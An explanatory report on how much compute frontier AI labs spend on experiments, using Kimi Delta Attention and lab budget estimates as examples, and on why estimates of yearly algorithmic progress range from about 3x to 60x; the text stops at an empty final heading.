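# Research compute and the pace of algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs

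## What research compute and algorithmic progress are

Research compute is the computing power an AI company uses to look for better ways to build its models. The goal is algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach a given level of ability with less computing power than before. Competition has pushed the leading companies, usually called frontier labs, to buy computing power much faster than they hire researchers. People inside and outside these labs disagree about whether buying more computing power speeds up algorithmic progress.

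The simple argument that more compute speeds algorithmic progress is that researchers find out whether an idea works by trying it, and more chips allow more trials. But people also have to come up with the ideas, write the code and interpret the results, and some trials take weeks however many spare chips the lab has. A lab that is short of good ideas, people or time may therefore gain little from more chips. The binding input is the one whose increase would speed research most, while more of the others would add little.

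Researchers measure compute, or computing power, in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operation) or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Training a language model means feeding it text in short pieces called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token a little better. The compute for a run grows with the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens, so researchers can reduce the compute a test needs by using a smaller model, less text or both.

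### One idea, from proposal to final run

Kimi Delta Attention is a good example because two companies have published what they did with it. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from the tokens before it. With full attention, the model keeps a record of every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Some designs save memory by compressing the earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size, which requires a method for choosing what to discard. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and in an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, all the old information in a head fades at the same rate. Researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, proposed Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025). It gives finer control by letting each row of the summary fade at its own rate.

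Coming up with a proposal like this takes almost no compute. It takes people who know the earlier designs and have an intuition for which of many possible changes are worth testing, a skill researchers call research taste. Nobody can predict how long coming up with one will take.

The first test can be very small. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies how to train when text is scarce, using models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All its experiments can run on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the longest run of an ordinary next-token model takes under 24 hours, or less than 200 chip-hours. One person can start several such runs at once if enough chips are available.

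A win at that size settles little, because the gap between two designs can change as models grow. In the comparison of eight attention designs in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025), a plain form of linear attention trailed the gated designs, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet, by about 14 per cent at 140 million parameters and by about 20 per cent at 1.7 billion. So labs repeat the test at rising sizes. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Inside Kimi Linear*, gives a second-hand account of how Moonshot did it: the team began with about 1 billion active parameters and moved up a size only when benchmark scores had improved at the current one. ("Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token; many recent models leave most of their parameters idle at each step.)

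Zhang and colleagues scaled up to a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They trained it with Kimi Delta Attention in most layers and compared it with a version that used full attention throughout, keeping the rest of the training recipe identical. The new design did better on every task they evaluated. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the team had hoped for a best-in-class model at this size but ran short of resources, and settled for a fair comparison that would justify using the idea in a later flagship. The run was interrupted frequently, according to the same account, and staff in China and California shared the work of watching it, so training at this size takes up people's time with repairs as well as thinking.

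Elapsed time also becomes a constraint. Each adjustment of a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so the adjustments must happen in order, and extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, which parallel work cannot shorten.

Developers then test the full design under conditions close to those of the final training run. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes this step in unusual detail. The team first tried Moonshot's idea in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, where replacing Gated DeltaNet with it cut the loss (the model's average error in predicting text) by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. They then trained four configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, starting from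 a baseline and adding new data, the new architecture and new training settings in turn. The four runs used 8 trillion tokens in total, compared with 17.5 trillion for the main stage of the final run.

Such trials take a lot of compute, but they reveal problems that don't appear in small ones. In a preliminary run the loss jumped, which the team had not seen in smaller models. They then found that a model with the original layer width but fewer layers failed in the same way, so they could test remedies with much less compute. Some of their methods for rewriting training text raised scores in small experiments, but the gains lost statistical significance once the team combined the methods, moved them to the target configuration or applied them at larger scale.

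A near-frontier experiment is a trial run that is a sizeable fraction of the largest current training run. Yandex's trials were much smaller than that, since its final model has about 3 billion active parameters, compared with 104 billion for Moonshot's largest. But each trial was a sizeable fraction of Yandex's own final run, using about a ninth as many tokens.

The final training run produces the model a lab releases. Yandex's whole project, including rebuilding the training text, took about six months. Moonshot used the idea in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, about nine months after the Kimi Linear paper. Sebastian Raschka calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot's November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and changed the other 24 attention layers, so the idea seems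 to have held up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar sequence at the company. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. OpenAI says a failure at any step can delay the whole loop. It also calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

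### Where a lab's compute goes

Experiment compute is the compute a lab uses for trial runs and tests, including training models that it never releases. All the compute Moonshot used to work on Kimi Delta Attention before K3 counts as experiment compute.

Since about 2025, labs have also used chips to run AI agents, which are systems that write code, launch experiments and read logs with some independence. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent compute a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day by November. A lab's own cost is presumably lower than its list price. Research compute is experiment compute plus the compute that runs these agents. R and D compute also includes the final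 training runs, and most published spending figures give this larger total. Readers therefore cannot tell directly from those figures how much labs spent on trying things out.

The remaining chips serve customers. They answer questions and bring in revenue, and they fall outside R and D compute altogether.

Labs can move chips between uses quite fast. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with its most capable class of models, called Astra. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to that class fell by 59.2 per cent, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

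### What counts as progress

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose an old training method needs 900,000 chip-hours to reach a given level of quality and a new method needs 300,000. The algorithmic gain is 3x. If the lab still uses 900,000 chip-hours with the new method, its effective compute is 2.7 million chip-hours, which means the model is as good as one the old method would produce with that much compute.

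In practice, gains usually come from several changes made together. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, claims an improvement of about 2.5x in scaling efficiency over the company's previous flagship, Kimi K2. It credits the new attention design, several other architectural changes, and better training and data recipes. The figure is Moonshot's own, and it does not isolate the contribution of Kimi Delta Attention.

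Most broad estimates of "algorithmic" progress include gains from better data. Across Yandex's four trial runs, the average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 69.1. New data supplied 3.9 of those 6.1 points, the architecture 1.7 and the training settings 0.5. The team made the changes in that order, and another order might have split the credit differently. An essay in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because it includes data, and that "software progress" is a better term.

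A second complication, raised in the same essay, is that the gain from a method can depend on the size of the run. A change that gives a 3x gain in a small model may give a much larger gain, or a smaller one, in a large model, so a single multiplier is a simplification. It also leaves out some benefits. Zhang and colleagues report that their design cuts the memory for stored context by up to 75 per cent and generates text up to six times as fast on very long inputs. Those savings make a finished model cheaper to run, which is separate from reducing the compute needed to train it.

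### Why twice the input may bring less than twice the progress

Ideas tend to get harder to find. Researchers try the changes that look easy and promising first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Each change they adopt also raises the baseline that the next one has to beat. A field can then need more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate, though a new line of work can make easy improvements available again for a while.

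Researchers working in parallel may also test the same idea without knowing it, particularly at rival companies that keep their results secret, and they cannot build on results that others have not yet produced. The gains from different ideas can overlap too. Raschka points out that Moonshot and its competitor DeepSeek both changed the residual path, the route by which a model carries information from layer to layer, in different ways. Each change may be a real improvement, but a lab that adopted both would have no reason to expect the full sum of the two gains.

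Much the same goes for chips. A lab with a fixed staff will probably have put its existing chips on the experiments it thinks best, so additional ones go to candidates further down the list. The compute exponent expresses how much is lost: it is the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more experiment compute, with labour held fixed. At an exponent of one half, ten per cent more experiment compute would raise research effort by about five per cent. (The equations behind this come later.)

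How low the exponent falls depends on whether chips and researchers are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can add, and substitutes if more of one can replace the other. In a restaurant kitchen with one oven and five cooks, the oven and the cooks are complements if every dish needs roasting, because a sixth cook adds nothing. They are partly substitutes if the cooks can move half the menu to the stove or plan the evening so that the oven is never empty. Researchers who are short of chips can likewise choose their experiments more carefully, or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question, as the Yandex team did with their cut-down model. How much this can make up for a shortage of chips is one of the main points in dispute.

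Even from inside a lab, it is hard to tell how much research compute affects the pace of algorithmic progress. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Over the same period, its researchers had started using coding agents and its supply of compute had grown significantly. Either could have contributed to the increase, and more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

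There are four competing views about which input most limits algorithmic progress. The first is that compute does, because labs have more ideas worth testing than chips to test them on, and progress speeds up when they get more chips. The second is that talent and ideas do, because the value of an experiment depends on the judgement of the people who design it, and the same researchers would mostly use extra chips to run worse experiments. The third is that time does, because large runs take weeks or months and researchers need the result of one before they can sensibly design the next. The fourth is that scarce compute encourages progress, because researchers who can't solve a problem by buying more compute look harder for efficient methods. On this view, plentiful compute may even remove their reason to look.

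## How much computing labs spend on experiments, and what the spending race adds

The first of these views assumes a shortage of chips, while the last concerns the effects of having plenty. Which view fits a frontier lab depends on how much compute its researchers have for experiments, and companies seldom publish that. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $7 billion on compute, including about $5 billion for R&D. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for only about a tenth of that $5 billion.

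### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only the 2024 share of the research compute cost, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the R&D total (training plus research) at $5 billion. A four-year schedule would put the total at $7 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI divided spending between "training" and "research", so the total is safer to use than either part.

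OpenAI did not publish the cost of its final runs either. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the biggest, for GPT-4.5, by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP used and converted that to dollars. Epoch AI's estimates for all the final runs add up to about $500 million.

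The ranges are wide, but the main finding holds even at the top of all three, where GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The spending total is a bigger concern, because the investor documents included projections for the last three months of 2024. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses, and found it plausible.

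Only part of the remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, because some of it paid for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another. Dollars also overstate how much computation experiments use, since OpenAI pays for rented chips even when they sit idle between runs or while someone looks for a bug, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

### The same pattern at smaller developers

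One company in one year could be a fluke. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R and D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much arithmetic the final runs took. Denain and Wu turned that into money with a simple formula:

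cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 25 per cent utilisation, and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation and price are both uncertain, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

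Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's R and D compute spending ($141 million over a year), 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's ($216 million) and 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's. A company behind the frontier might spend a higher percentage on final runs because it can learn from the leaders what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's percentage is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's percentage also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers it to about 12 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind them. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies.

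All of these are outside estimates, but the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, measured their own chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 82.2 per cent went to development (trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings). In the group's earlier work, the figure was about 50 per cent. The share rose because modern models go through more training stages, each of which needs its own trials. Development took 68.5 per cent of the compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It took more than 91 per cent at every stage of post-training, the shorter later stages that shape how the model answers.

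One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and is trained to favor the good ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, says the theory of this stage is less developed, so the team had to find good settings by experiment. The report puts the cost of training the flagship at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, all 8.34 million chip-hours would cost almost $17 million.

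These ratios are surprisingly close, given that OpenAI's R&D budget was hundreds of times larger than the cost of Olmo 3. But failed runs and searches for the right learning rate count as development even if nobody learns anything they can use in the next model. The 80 or 90 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share developers spend looking for better algorithms, and the true share could be well below it.

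### How fast the totals are growing

OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 cloud bill.

Computing capacity has grown faster than spending because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It estimates OpenAI's capacity from the electrical power of the company's data centres, which OpenAI has disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's extra power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling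 at about that time, and calculates how many chips that power could run. This gives about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill and rental prices. This second estimate is close to the first for 2025 but is higher for the end of 2024, at 506,000, which would make the growth during 2025 about 3.2x instead of 4.5x.

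| Lab | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The totals include the chips used to serve customers. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some for cloud customers. Outsiders can only guess how the chips are divided among these uses.

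OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their growth depends on what the big technology companies build. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in the plans announced in January. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022.

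Labs spend so much on compute partly because they fear falling behind rivals. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while he was trying to catch up with the leaders and hire their researchers. OpenAI sent its investors a memo estimating that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI's 1.9, which suggests that investors treat computing capacity as a measure of who is winning. Customer demand is another reason. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast would need more chips even if it had no rivals.

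This pace of spending may not last. In a Bank of America survey described in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending.

### What researchers have to share the chips with

Most new AI computing capacity never reaches the labs' researchers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs in the table together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Inside the labs, researchers compete with customers for compute. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024 and about half in 2025, so while the bill rose by roughly 140 per cent, R and D spending rose by roughly 60 to 80 per cent, from about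 $5 billion to between $8 billion and $9 billion. R and D capacity, measured in chips, rose more than spending did. If the same split held for the fleet at the end of each year, it grew between two- and threefold during 2025.

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Its customers have multiplied since then. In 2026 the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its compute bill for 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely causes of the tight supply in 2026 and of a roughly 30 per cent rise in the price of a chip-hour. A rise of that size means a research team with a fixed budget can buy almost a quarter fewer chip-hours.

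Large training runs are the second use that competes for the chips. They make up a small share of annual spending, but they occupy their chips for months. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents in 2024, so a GPT-4.5 run on 60,000 chips would have taken roughly a sixth to a half of the fleet while it lasted. That would have made it harder for a researcher to get a few thousand chips that summer.

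GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers an explanation that is relevant to how scarce experiment compute was. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then made post-training far more productive by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and still match the original model's performance.

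The obvious next step was to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI couldn't do this in time. The methods needed a lot of testing, each test takes longer and costs more on a bigger model, and the team would also have had to collect more training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released that. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still cost more in total than developing GPT-4.5.

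If Epoch AI is right, a company with about $9 billion of R&D compute a year ran short of compute for the experiments it most wanted. But Epoch reconstructed this from outside the company, which may also have chosen a smaller model partly because it is cheaper to serve. The case also doesn't show whether the company was short of chips or short of time, since a lab with twice as many chips would still have had to wait for each large test to finish.

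Research agents are the newest use of labs' research compute. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher's daily agent use reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62 per cent from September, and that the heaviest tenth of users consumed more than nine times as much. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's account of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, up from 0.5.

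By a rough calculation, if use stayed at October's level for 250 working days, every thousand researchers would consume at least $800 million of agent compute a year at list prices. That is small compared with a $50 billion compute budget. But if use kept doubling every month, it would be 16 times as large after four months, and agents would take a serious amount of compute from experiments. OpenAI would presumably ration agent use before then.

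### Whether compute is abundant inside a lab

Labs probably have enough computing for small experiments. According to Epoch AI, a lab with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. GPT-4 was the largest model OpenAI had released in 2023. A test on eight chips, like those that began the search for better attention designs, would use a negligible share of that lab's computing.

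Near-frontier experiments need more compute as the largest models grow. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If a lab's R&D compute grows only two- or threefold in that time, the lab can run fewer trials at, say, a tenth of the largest run than it could the year before. Labs avoided this problem for a while. Epoch AI points out that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so labs' computing fleets grew much faster than the models people were using. Epoch AI expected that gap to close once developers had learned to scale up post-training.

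OpenAI's researchers also seem to have few spare chips. After the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, most of the freed chips went to other models within a week, and researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for them. They would have had less reason to hurry if they already had more compute than they needed. This doesn't show how good the other experiments were. If talent and ideas set the pace of progress, they were probably experiments that nobody had thought worth running before.

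The closest thing to direct evidence of whether researchers have compute to spare is a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If they had compute to spare, they should have offered a larger share of it than of headcount, not a smaller one. The questions were hypothetical and people may be bad at judging such trades, but the people doing the experiments don't seem to feel that compute is abundant.

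## How fast AI algorithms have improved, and why estimates differ

The main estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year run from about 3x to about 60x, and their error bars span an even wider range. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things and partly because data on how much compute recent models took is poor. Labs have multiplied their computing capacity several times over since 2023, and researchers need to know how fast algorithms have improved to tell whether that growth has sped up progress.

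### Subtracting what compute explains

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much more capable models have become, work out how much of the improvement extra training compute would have produced anyway, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple formula for this:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

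Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Suppose a company releases a new model a year after its last one, trained with three times as much compute. The new model scores 0.48 higher on the scale Ho, Denain and colleagues use, a little under half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Their average k was 0.168. At that value, the company would have needed about 17 times as much compute (e^(0.48 ÷ 0.168)) to get the same improvement from its old methods. It used only 3 times as much, so the remaining factor of about 6 counts as algorithmic progress.

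That factor of 6 includes everything other than compute, even mistakes. If outsiders guessed that the new model took three times as much compute, but it really took six, the true factor is about 3. The value of k matters even more. Ho, Denain and colleagues got values between 0.12 and 0.20 from different model families. In this example, 0.12 gives a rate of 18x and 0.20 gives less than 4x.

The remainder also includes the effects of better data and of any compute that outsiders leave out, such as a long stage of reinforcement learning after pre-training. If the company changed only its training text, the calculation would still show a sixfold improvement in "algorithms". Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an extreme case. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who worked on several of the main estimates, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small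 model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. The calculation shows a gain of more than 30x, but only because it ignores the compute that trained BERT.

### The main estimates

The best-known figure is about 3x a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by how well each model predicted text from WikiText and the Penn Treebank, two standard test collections, and fitted this equation for the loss:

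loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

The effective number of parameters is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady rate, and effective data is defined the same way. A model from 2020 can then use fewer parameters, less text or both to match an older model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

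On this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x. A later recalculation on updated data gave the same central figure but a wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x. At the central rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000x, compared with roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that they never saw a gain that large between actual models in their data. Their estimate covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it is best treated as historical.

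Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made a newer estimate in 2025 that includes some gains from post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, gives this estimate as 3.5x a year for pre-training and post-training together. Ho's list of estimates in the Epoch AI newsletter gives it as 3x, with a 95 per cent interval of 2x to 40x, and classes it as mostly about pre-training. The difference between 3x and 3.5x is small compared with that interval.

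AI benchmarks go out of date, which makes all this work harder. Models soon get nearly everything right on a test, and after that it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then applied the formula above. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.3 a year, which gives a rate of about 6x.

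They gave a wide plausible range, 1x to 50x, mostly because they had little evidence about k. To estimate it, they needed models of different sizes built with the same methods and data, and they found only twelve, in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first generation gives a rate of 5x, the second 4x and the third 20x. They were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate also depends on which models they track. When they tracked the models that used the best methods of their time, regardless of capability, the rate rose from 6x to 9x.

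Ho's personal estimate, published in 2026, is about 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2x and 50x. He says his estimate could change from day to day. It is higher than older figures partly because they mostly leave out post-training, where early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. But at 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Ho finds hard to reconcile with two designs that don't look that different.

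The highest estimates come from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of fixed scores on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x. Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving more to scores where many successive models had set a new low for compute, and less to the lowest scores, where he lacked data on early, weak models. His overall estimate, which also draws on other people's work, was 20x a year.

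| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Rate per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model of loss | about 3x | 1.5–64x (95 per cent, revised) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training, some post-training | Statistical model | 3–3.5x | 2–40x (95 per cent) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | Combined benchmark scale | about 6x | 1–50x (range across model families) |
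| Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter | All training | Personal judgement | about 10x | 2–50x (80 per cent) |
| Scher | Catching up to existing models, 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach a fixed score | 16–60x | 2–200x (80 per cent, around his own guess of 20x) |

Several other figures fall near the low end of the table, which makes 3x look better supported than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, cites two figures similar to the halving time of about 8 months. One is a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other is 3x, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of using finished models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A company can cut the cost of running a model without making it cheaper to train, so the agreement between training figures and price figures may be partly a coincidence.

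The most recent figure for pre-training also suggests a rate of around 3x a year. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss had fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5x a year. But GPT-2's loss is now a very easy target, and they say a fuller measure would include what models can do as well as how well they predict text.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

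Scher's rates are much higher mainly because he measured how fast other developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable, can sometimes read how the leader reached it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed, which makes it easy for the next developer to use far less.

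In Scher's data, for example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. As Scher says, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. The estimated rate of progress for that score is 30,000x a year, and still about 3,000x without Grok 3. At the next score up, 50, he had only two models to compare, and the rate was 2x.

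A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were both widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the numbers were too high, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and because newer models generate more reasoning before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Asked for a forecast for the following year, the commenter gave about 13x, not far from Scher's 20x. So a catch-up rate above 10x seems fairly plausible.

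Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach a new capability. Nobody tests this directly, because it would mean spending an enormous amount on outdated methods. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models instead, which is why the estimates in the upper rows of the table depend so heavily on k.

The frontier rate is the relevant one for judging what labs get from their research compute. A follower that distils a leading model saves compute, but some of that saving comes from compute the leader used. Ho also points out that distillation does not help a leader surpass its own best model. The catch-up rate could therefore be very high even if frontier research were slow.

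In both cases, the estimate depends on the level of capability chosen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues checked their main result by looking at how quickly later models matched particular older ones with less compute. The rate was about 4x a year for GPT-2's level and under 2x for that of Megatron-LM, a larger model that Nvidia released in 2019. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* had already found that in computer vision, an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since old methods can reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. A hard target makes algorithms look responsible for almost all of the progress, because the old methods might never have reached it at any realistic scale.

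### Why the data since 2024 are weak

Cunningham and colleagues say that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and they want labs to publish training compute, among other things. This uncertainty greatly affects the results. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200x, which fell when he corrected the compute figures for a couple of models in Epoch AI's database. He also had to leave out important models such as OpenAI's o1 because nobody had a good estimate of their compute.

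Post-training makes training compute harder to estimate. When nearly all of it went into pre-training, outsiders could estimate it fairly well from the size of a model and the amount of text. Labs now use much more compute for reinforcement learning and disclose little about it. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 0.56 higher on the Rosetta Stone scale. With k at 0.168, that is a gain of at least 28x between two models that OpenAI released in the same year. Some of this is a real improvement in methods, since reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. But GPT-5 got its score while set to reason at length, so some of the gain comes from using more compute to answer each question.

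Ho describes another problem with one of his own papers, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date, when in fact their methods clearly differ. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the paper's estimate in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

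The evidence supports a frontier rate of several times a year but doesn't support choosing 3x over 10x. Cunningham and colleagues measure the economic return to AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so for the same growth in effort, a rate of 10x gives a return about twice as high as a rate of 3x. The uncertainty also makes it unlikely that these estimates alone could show whether progress sped up as labs' compute grew.

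### Better methods or better data

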